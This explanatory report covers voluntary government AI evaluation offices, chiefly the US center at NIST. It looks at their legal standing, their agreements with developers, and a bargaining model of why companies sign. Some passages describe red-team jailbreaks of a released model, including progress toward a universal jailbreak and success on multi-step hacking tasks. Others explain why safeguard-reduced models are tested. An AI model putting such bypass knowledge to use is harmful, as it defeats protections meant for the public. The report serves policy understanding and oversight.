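# Voluntary government AI evaluation offices and how they secure commitments from developers

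## What these offices are and what they may do

An AI evaluation office is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mostly for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so the developer, the company that trained the model, decides whether the office can test it and on what terms. Governments began opening these offices in November 2023. The American one is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names in three years. Its closest counterpart is the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom.

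### The US center and its three names

The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in a November 2023 press release, *At the Direction of President Biden*. Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the institute was to help the department carry out its new duties. According to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for marking AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers.

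Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He declared in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Its tasks no longer included marking AI-generated content. The center was now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to examine the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and to argue abroad against regulation of American technology.

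The center got its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and that, for now, the two terms have the same meaning in federal law. The "SI systems" in the center's current documents are therefore ordinary AI systems, not superintelligence in the older sense of a machine that far outthinks people.

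The US center, to use a name that outlasts the letterhead, has six tasks on its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

- help write security guidelines and voluntary industry standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess American and adversary systems, the uptake of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
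- look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- work out test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, both against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and in the making of international standards.

Apart from the new vocabulary, this list is nearly word for word the one from June 2025. One small difference is that it omits NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which the earlier list named twice as a partner. The NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a separate body with a similar name, is a membership group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new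 name, scope and call for members* reports.

### Why NIST cannot give orders, and what the center rests on

NIST, founded in 1901, is the federal government's measurement laboratory. Its scientists maintain the country's reference standards for time and mass, do research, and write technical guidelines on subjects from encryption to building materials. Congress gave NIST no power to license, inspect or fine AI developers. Private companies have to follow a NIST guideline only if something else requires it, such as a contract or another agency's rule.

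The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts the US center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. The US center does only the testing, and it relies on developers to give it access to their models.

The center operates under instructions from two presidents and their commerce secretaries, and under NIST's general authority to do research and work with industry. That authority includes section 22A of NIST's governing act, under which NIST develops AI frameworks, standards and guidelines for voluntary use. Congress has not established the center by statute, but it has funded it, with up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

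The center can ask companies for models to test without a founding statute, but its survival and independence are less secure without one. One secretary set it up by press release, and another can redirect or close it the same way. In October 2026, a Reuters story carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. No founding law settled whether they belonged at NIST.

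Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to give the center a basis in law. At a hearing in January 2026, he argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center should have a legal basis, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, according to the committee's record. The bill would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

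The bill would make the center more durable but leave it just as dependent on developers' consent. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), developers would still enter agreements voluntarily, and the director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use what a company shares with the center to regulate the activity in question. The center could run classified as well as unclassified evaluations, which would expand its current tasks. The whole section would expire five years after enactment, which limits the durability it would add.

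Congress had not passed such a law by the start of December 2026. The committee vote did not settle the center's budget. Obernolte proposed a much larger one but withdrew the amendment, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, and the full House does not appear to have taken up the bill since. Senators went home before the November elections without advancing any comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A wider bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also put the center into law and have it certify the private auditors that large developers would have to hire, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Trahan was reworking that bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech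 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, when any bill that has not become law expires and must be reintroduced.

### What an evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which evaluators give a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and score its performance. In cybersecurity, they might give the model practice networks with known weaknesses and measure the share it breaks into. In biology, they might ask it to find the error in a laboratory procedure and compare its answers with those of specialists. The conditions matter as much as the tasks, because a model will often do better with more attempts, more time or better software tools. A result therefore shows the minimum a model can do, and someone who works with it for longer may get more out of it.

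Scoring has become harder as developers turn models into agents, systems that carry out a long series of steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake along the way, which evaluators will find only if they read the full record of its steps.

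An office can do a fair amount of this without anyone's permission. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run them. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the center has published an assessment of the model on the NIST site. It has also tested several models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Once an American company puts a closed model on sale, the center can in principle buy access like any other customer.

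An office needs a developer's consent to get what the developer does not sell, most obviously access to a model before release. If testers find early enough that a model gives real help to someone planning an attack, the developer can still strengthen its protections or delay the launch. After release, users already have the model, and if its weights are open, the developer cannot take it back.

The office may also want a reduced-safeguard model, a version from which the developer has removed some or all of the protections against misuse, because refusals can hide a model's ability. Suppose a model with its protections in place is given 100 hacking exercises, refuses 70 and solves 20 of the remaining 30. It scores 20 per cent, the same as a weaker model that tries all 100 and solves 20. If the refused exercises were no harder than the others, the first model could have solved about 67, and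 an attacker who got around the refusals could use that ability. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only by testing the version without protections. They also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the protections are to get around.

Finally, an office benefits from seeing the developer's own test results. A developer has usually run far more tests on its model than a small office could, and knows more about how the model was made. With the results and enough detail on how the developer obtained them, the office can repeat a sample of the tests, test for things the developer did not, and ask why two tests of the same ability gave different results. Without them, the office has to start from scratch, often with only days or weeks before the launch.

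### Asking, demanding, restricting

Government offices that deal with AI developers differ most in what happens when a company says no.

The US center can only ask developers to submit models, and a developer that refuses breaks no law. The UK institute also has no power to require submission or penalize refusal. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in February 2025, and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is much larger than the US center, with about eight times the budget according to the Associated Press, so it has more to offer developers that cooperate.

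A second kind of office may demand information. The United States had one for a little over a year. *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, a Commerce Department release from October 2023, described Biden's order as a combination of reporting requirements and voluntary measures. NIST handled the voluntary work, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, handled the reporting. Under the order, which drew on the Defense Production Act of 1950, companies training the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their own safety tests. The bureau could insist on seeing a test report, but the order gave it no say over whether the model went on sale. The bureau proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the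 order.

Unlike the voluntary offices, the European Commission's AI Office has had legal powers behind it since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Acting through the office, the Commission may require documents and information from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the Union, it may evaluate the model itself, with access to the model's interface or source code. It may then order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and may fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

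American law has nothing comparable. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets out a framework that invites developers to show the government certain models before others receive them, but expressly excludes mandatory licensing or preclearance. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this framework with a November 2026 bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release, and developers could generally deploy those models only after acting on the agency's recommendations.

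An office with more legal power does not necessarily see a model earlier. The EU act applies to models that a company places on the European market, so the Commission can use its strongest powers only at or after release. The US center cannot order developers to do anything, yet by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, MeriTalk reported. It got those models through agreements that developers were free to decline.

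Most of the other national offices can also only request cooperation from developers. The institutes in Japan, Canada and Singapore do research and testing and have no power to compel developers. South Korea's institute is the same kind of body, but it works alongside a science ministry that can investigate companies and require documents from them under the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026.

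## What an agreement with a developer contains

The US center has announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The text of these agreements is not public. Outsiders know about the terms from two NIST press releases, a few remarks by the companies, and what the two sides have done since. These sources show roughly what each side gives the other, but not how early a developer must hand over a model, which models count, or what happens if the developer stops cooperating.

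### Five signatories and a holdout

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described each agreement as a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

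The two companies later renegotiated. NIST disclosed this in May 2026, in half a sentence of *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, without naming the companies, dating the change or giving the new wording. It said only that earlier partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. The plan came out in July 2025, so the companies must have settled the new terms between then and May 2026. MeriTalk and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took the sentence to mean earlier deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a reading that fits the record less well.

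Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the new agreements that NIST announced in the same release, on 5 May 2026. NIST had shifted its emphasis since 2024 from safety research to national security and international competition, and it did not mention the UK institute. It also described models with reduced safeguards, classified testing and evaluators from other agencies, none of which it had mentioned in 2024. Some of this may already have happened, unannounced, under the older memoranda.

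In June 2026 Meta had not signed an agreement, and the administration was pressing the company by email to submit its models, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department. A Meta spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said the company expected to sign soon. Two weeks later Meta released an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1 (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). No agreement appears to have been announced by early December.

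An agreement with Meta would give the center more now than it once would have. The center could download Meta's Llama models without asking because their weights were open, but it can't do that with Muse Spark, which is closed.

Whether Meta is the only holdout depends on who counts as a major developer. In May, Tom's Hardware wrote that all five major American labs had joined, a count that excluded Meta. The five also don't include Amazon and Nvidia, which train their own models, or any Chinese developer.

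### Which models, and how early

The main thing a developer provides is access to models before release. The 2024 announcement's phrase "major new models" leaves unclear which releases are covered, because a company may train one large model and then sell smaller versions, faster versions and incremental updates. An update can matter as much as a new model if the extra training made it better at hacking. In 2026 NIST dropped the phrase and wrote that the agreements "enable" evaluation before models are publicly available, which could mean that developers must submit every model or that they may choose to submit some.

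No public term sets a minimum period of pre-release access either. A developer could hand over a model two days before launch and still have given access before release, but evaluators can do very little in two days. By comparison, Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before trusted partners such as infrastructure companies receive it. A covered model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The 30-day period belongs to a separate voluntary framework, which the White House finalised in August 2026 but had not published by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is unknown whether the center's agreements now use the same 30 days.

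A promise of access "before release" may not cover models that a company uses only in-house, because such models have no release date. Some of the evaluations the center had completed by May 2026 were of models that NIST said "remain unreleased", though developers may not have been required to share them.

After release, the developer continues to give the center access, so the center can test the model again when someone finds a new way around its protections. This access presumably includes more than an ordinary subscription does, such as higher usage limits or help from the company's engineers, but neither side has described the difference.

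The most sensitive thing a developer supplies is a model with reduced safeguards. NIST says developers "frequently" provide one, which implies not always. A company can switch off the separate filters that screen requests and answers, but the model may still refuse some requests because of its training. The company can also supply a version without that training, which shows more of what the model can do. The public terms do not specify which kind the center should get, or whether it receives the weights or a connection to a model on the company's servers. With a connection, the company keeps control of the model but could see the evaluators' questions.

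### Other agencies and classified tests

Evaluators cannot send classified test material to a company's ordinary servers. A test about nuclear weapons, for example, may contain classified facts in both its questions and its correct answers. Someone has to run the model on a system approved for secret material, which may put a copy of the weights outside the developer's control.

NIST says the 2026 agreements "support" testing in classified environments, which leaves such testing optional, although Nextgov/FCW reported that the models will undergo it. The tests cover threats that a developer cannot assess alone because it lacks the secret information, but the developer may not get the full results. Its safety engineers need security clearances to read a classified report, and NIST has not explained how the center would describe a weakness to engineers without clearances.

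Evaluators from other agencies may also take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the group of government experts that the center convenes. One agreement can thus involve several agencies, with the center as the developer's main contact. It is unclear whether a visiting agency may keep what it learns and use it for its own work. A measurement laboratory wants to know how well a model can attack a network, while an intelligence agency may also want to use the model to attack one. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to assess both offensive and defensive uses of advanced models. The order's framework is separate from the center's agreements, but some of the same agencies may be involved in both.

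### Feedback, research and publication

The center offers its evaluators' time and their findings. If they find a way around a model's protections, they can tell the developer how they did it. The developer can then try to fix the weakness, but it does not have to. NIST says the agreements are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements".

Joint research produces methods that both sides can use again. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's work with the center would include testing its models, assessing safeguards and helping to reduce risks to national security and public safety, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Neither side has said who owns a test they build together, or whether the center may run it on a competitor's model. Doing so could skew comparisons between companies, because a developer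 that helped write a test will know better than its rivals how to do well on it.

The agreements also support "information-sharing", which could mean anything from a phone call to a full set of the company's own test results. A developer might reasonably want to limit what it shares. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies taking part in the framework under Executive Order 14409 could face more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on, and what they found when they tried to break it.

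The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves published blog posts about security fixes they had made after working with the US center and the UK institute, and NIST directed readers to those posts. This may mean that a developer has to approve what is published, or that everyone involved preferred to have the developers publish it.

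The center has published less recently. The Associated Press reported that in August 2026 Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed. The agreements might forbid publication, or officials might have chosen not to publish, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the text. That month the White House was also preparing to discuss its separate cyber tests with developers. It did not say how it would report the results or whether it would make any of them public, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*. It had invited Meta to those talks, so a company without an announced agreement can still be asked to take part in the cyber tests.

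### Legal form and trade secrets

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, without creating duties that a court will enforce. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, accordingly called the 2024 documents non-binding. The name supports that reading, but a court would look at the wording, which is not public. Some clauses, most likely those on confidentiality, could be binding even if the rest are not. The status of the 2026 documents is harder to judge because NIST calls them only "agreements".

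The main alternative is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. Congress created this form in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with companies. Both sides may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the partner may contribute money. NIST uses CRADAs for members of its AI consortium. The center also signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computing across organisations, and NIST announced it in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The center has not used the term when announcing its agreements with developers. This is weak evidence that those agreements take some other form, because NIST may simply not have labelled them.

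The form of an agreement matters most for secrecy, but two laws protect what a developer hands over, whatever the agreement is called. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such secrets without legal authority.

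They are a poorer fit for what the center finds out itself. Suppose a developer supplies a confidential description of its filters, and the center's staff find a way past them that works in 40 per cent of attempts. The exemption covers the description because it came from the company, but it may not cover the 40 per cent figure, which is the government's own finding. Under a CRADA, the laboratory could withhold that finding for up to five years if it would have been confidential had the company produced it. Under a memorandum, the center would have to find another exemption, such as the one for classified information, or argue that releasing the figure would reveal what the company had told it.

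Legal protection does not prevent theft, and the Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Developers may also worry that a regulator will use their test results against them. None of the terms made public so far forbids this, though H.R. 9363, the pending bill to put the center into law, would.

The length of the agreements and the terms for leaving them are also unknown. Memoranda and CRADAs commonly let either side withdraw on written notice. Even a binding promise to submit models would be hard to enforce, because the Justice Department would have to sue on NIST's behalf and persuade a judge to act in the few weeks before a launch. The center would also be in court against a company whose help it needs for the next test.

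### What the British documents add

The British government has been more open. The UK institute's parent department published the memoranda it signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both are short, non-binding statements of intent.

The two memoranda are much less helpful on testing. Most of their content concerns the use of AI in public services and the wider economy, and only a few lines concern the institute. Anthropic is to work with it on research into capabilities and security risks, and OpenAI is to share technical information with it. Neither memorandum specifies how long before release the institute should receive a model, or who may publish the results. Together they give little more detail about how a test is arranged than the two American press releases do.

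Other British agreements involve the institute more directly. Google DeepMind announced a research memorandum with it in December 2025 that covers joint publications and shared access to models and data. Fox Business reported that in May 2026 Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute similar to its American one.

How confidential a developer's results stay also depends on which other governments an office shares them with. The British and American offices signed a partnership in April 2024. Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June, and the institute passed its results to the US center under a memorandum between the two, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic did not sign its own agreement with the US center until August. It is unclear whether the renegotiated American agreements allow the center to send results to the UK institute.

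### When a developer withholds one model

A hypothetical company, Northfield, has an agreement with the US center and has already submitted two models. It finishes a third, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and plans to launch it in five weeks. A competitor is also about to launch, and Northfield decides to skip the government test.

The center may not know that the model exists, since no public term requires a developer to report what it is training. Suppose the staff hear about it from Northfield engineers during a joint research project and ask for access. Northfield replies that the model is only an update of the previous one and does not need a new test. The center can point to the agreement's definition of covered models, if it has one. Otherwise, the two sides disagree and nobody has a known duty to settle the matter.

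The center could end the agreement in protest, but it would lose the research project and probably access to the next model too. It would more likely ask the commerce secretary or the White House to call Northfield. Officials tried this with Meta in June 2026, and The Next Web described the result as a standoff "of pressure rather than penalty". Officials could also invite Northfield to submit the model under Executive Order 14409, but Northfield could decline that as well.

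Going public would be risky. Northfield has not announced the model, so its existence may be a trade secret, and the agreement may forbid the center from mentioning it.

Northfield launches the model five weeks later. The center can now buy access, but Northfield's terms of use, like many developers', may ban hacking exercises, and the company could close the account. Even if the center can run its tests, it can test only the version with safeguards. If the tests take three weeks, the public will have had the model for three weeks by the time the results arrive. If Northfield had kept the model for its own use, the center could not have bought access at all.

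Other parts of the government can give developers orders. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Anthropic found the order so impractical that it switched both off worldwide, according to The Next Web. The center could ask for a similar order against Northfield, but without testing the model it would have little evidence to support the request.

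## Why developers agree

Working with the US center takes time and staff, yet five large American developers have signed agreements with it. They may want what the office offers, or they may fear what the government will do if voluntary testing fails, a prospect economists call a background threat. A company can have both motives, but the difference matters to the office because developers that signed out of fear may withdraw once the threat fades.

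### What the office can offer

The most tangible benefit is free work by skilled testers, who can find a model's weaknesses before criminals do. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model the UK institute had tested. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote that his colleagues had needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak drew harmful answers to single questions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), after two more days of work it sometimes succeeded on hacking tasks with several steps.

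Government testers may also have secret information, such as the attack methods that intelligence agencies have seen hostile states try. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the US center's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found elsewhere in the national security establishment. The center needs other agencies to join a test before it can offer either.

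Government testing may also reassure customers. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use the newest models if they cannot judge the risks. The US center does not certify models, so developers have to advertise its work themselves. Anthropic did so in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which cited testing by the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff as evidence that the model's safeguards were strong. Anthropic wrote the statement on the day the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw the model, so the testing had not reassured everyone in government.

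Finally, a single contact in government should spare a company from dealing with each agency separately. Anthropic still dealt with many. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the offices the company had worked with over the previous ten weeks: the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and several national security agencies.

### What access costs

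A developer that waits for a government test may launch later than a competitor that does not. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour testing, acknowledge this disadvantage. They also doubt that the US center has enough staff to handle a long queue, and cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to six model releases in a recent three-month span. The delay is shorter if the government tests a model while the developer is finishing its own checks.

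Access also puts secrets at risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the confidentiality terms closely before joining the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. It warned that data about software vulnerabilities could later be disclosed under subpoena. It also saw a commercial risk in the choice of trusted partners, because companies with early access to a powerful model gain an advantage over those without it.

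Developers also risk an unwelcome finding. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale, Davies published his account of the model's jailbreak. He described "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Three days later Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The two statements are compatible, but most companies would rather not have to explain that during launch week. A private finding can be awkward too, because the developer can no longer claim ignorance if someone exploits the weakness.

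### A bargaining model

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Segerson and Miceli studied a similar choice. A regulator offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement, and both know that lawmakers may impose a compulsory scheme if the firm refuses. Their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, noted that an agreement can be cheaper for both sides, because the firm has more flexibility and the regulator spends less on administration.

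A simplified version of their model fits AI testing. A developer signs when

C − B ≤ d × L

C is the cost of giving the office access, and B is the benefit the developer gets from the testing. L is what a compulsory scheme would cost the developer, and d is how much the developer's own refusal raises the chance of that scheme.

The inequality comes from comparing the developer's expected costs of signing and refusing. If the developer signs, it incurs C, gains B, and still faces some chance, s, of the compulsory scheme, so its expected cost is C − B + s × L. If it refuses, it faces a higher chance, r, and its expected cost is r × L. The expected cost of signing is no higher than that of refusing when C − B is no more than (r − s) × L, and d is r − s. A law that is certain to pass whatever the developer does gives it no reason to sign, because r and s are the same.

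Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving access costs a developer $40 million (C) and brings it $15 million in benefits (B), for a net cost of $25 million, and that it would lose $200 million under a compulsory scheme (L). If refusing would make the scheme 20 percentage points more likely (d = 0.20), signing avoids an expected loss of $40 million, so the developer signs. If refusing would add only 5 points (d = 0.05), the expected loss is $10 million, so the developer refuses. The break-even point is 12.5 points.

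The strength of the threat also limits how much the office can ask for. The developer would accept access costs of up to 55 when d is 0.20, but only up to 25 when d is 0.05. An office with a weak threat could still get a signature by asking for less, such as two days of access instead of two weeks, or a model with all its safeguards on. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of how much access the office obtained.

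### Why a shared threat is weak

The example has one developer. When several face the same possible law, each is tempted to let the others do the cooperating.

Suppose the figures above apply to each of six developers, and each refusal makes a law 5 points more likely. Each developer compares the 25 it would lose by signing with the expected loss of 10 it would avoid, and refuses. If all six refuse, the law becomes 30 points more likely and each faces an expected loss of 60. Each would have been better off if all six had signed and lost 25. No developer can fix this by signing alone, because most of the benefit would go to the other five.

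Some companies may sign even though they are tempted to free-ride on those that do. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that has to meet a joint pollution target or face an emissions tax. They found that a subgroup of firms still has an incentive to take part. Something similar could happen if a government would legislate unless at least four of six AI developers signed. Once exactly four have signed, each of them knows that the law will follow if it leaves, while the other two can stay out without triggering the law.

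The government can avoid the problem by threatening only the company that refuses. Suppose officials would respond to half of all refusals with an order that costs the refuser 60. The expected loss from refusing is 30, which is more than the 25 the developer would lose by signing, so it signs. This threat works even though the order would cost the developer less than a third as much as the law, because other companies' cooperation can't protect a refuser from the order.

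A targeted threat works only if signing offers some protection. If officials are as likely to penalise a developer that signs as one that doesn't, d is zero, and even a very large penalty gives no reason to sign.

Political scientists have studied the same question under the name "shadow of hierarchy", the prospect of government intervention behind a voluntary arrangement. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examined self-regulation in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation prompted industry to regulate itself. Once the companies had averted the legislation, they carried out their promises under a much weaker threat. How well they performed depended on market incentives, which differed between the two sectors in the study.

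A credible threat can fail even at the start. Niclas Meyer studied the European intermodal transport industry, which moves goods by a combination of ship, rail and road. The European Commission threatened to legislate, the industry believed it would, and officials had unusual control over the process, but the threat did not have the effect the theory predicted.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

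Two penalties in the first half of 2026 fell on a single developer, Anthropic. The first had nothing to do with model testing.

Early in the year, the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* dates the designation to February, while Tom's Hardware dates it to March. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across government.

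The dispute went to court, where a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still open in early May. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) said the legal battle concerned a $200 million contract and the terms on which the military could use AI. By then the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt newer Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

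Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become director of the US center, but lost the job after four days. White House officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited The Washington Post.

Other developers could learn from the affair that this administration would single out an American AI company for punishment, but not that it would do so for refusing a test. Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024 and was punished for refusing the military's terms of use. It held out despite the penalty, so for some demands C may be too high for any realistic threat to secure compliance. Anthropic may have renegotiated its agreement with the center to repair relations, but the new agreement may also predate the designation.

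### The review order that shrank

The threat of a compulsory industry-wide scheme peaked in the first week of May 2026. On 4 May The New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order to require government oversight of AI models before release. According to AFP's summary, a working group of executives and officials would examine possible review procedures. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company had declined to release it publicly. A White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation".

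The plans were unsettled even then. Axios wrote that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Under a separate plan, the Pentagon would have led safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One source told Axios that work on this plan had started before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

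NIST announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, one day after the Times report. Such agreements take more than a day to negotiate, so the report probably did not prompt them. The companies could have learned of the plans earlier, since officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. The press accounts do not mention Microsoft or xAI at those briefings.

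The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, made the threat sound larger. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported him saying that developers might be allowed to release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The comparison implied a licence, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. According to Kahn, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

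The text that the White House prepared for signing no longer had a compulsory part. Under the leaked draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein worked from, agencies were to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to qualify, then give the government and trusted partners access for up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to him that week to ask for compulsory testing.

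On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air.

Trump told reporters that he postponed signing the order because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He thought it "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). He may also have postponed it because several chief executives could not attend the signing, according to some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

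Most accounts credit or blame David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. He called Trump that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". Kahn, relying on press accounts, wrote that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run xAI and Meta, made similar calls. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the order.

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. BGR, a lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the earlier text. The period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the agencies would now consult NIST through the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

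Some of this fits the bargaining model. Three companies signed with the center when a compulsory scheme looked most likely. Meta had not signed by then, and it had less reason to sign once Trump showed he would drop even a voluntary order after a few phone calls.

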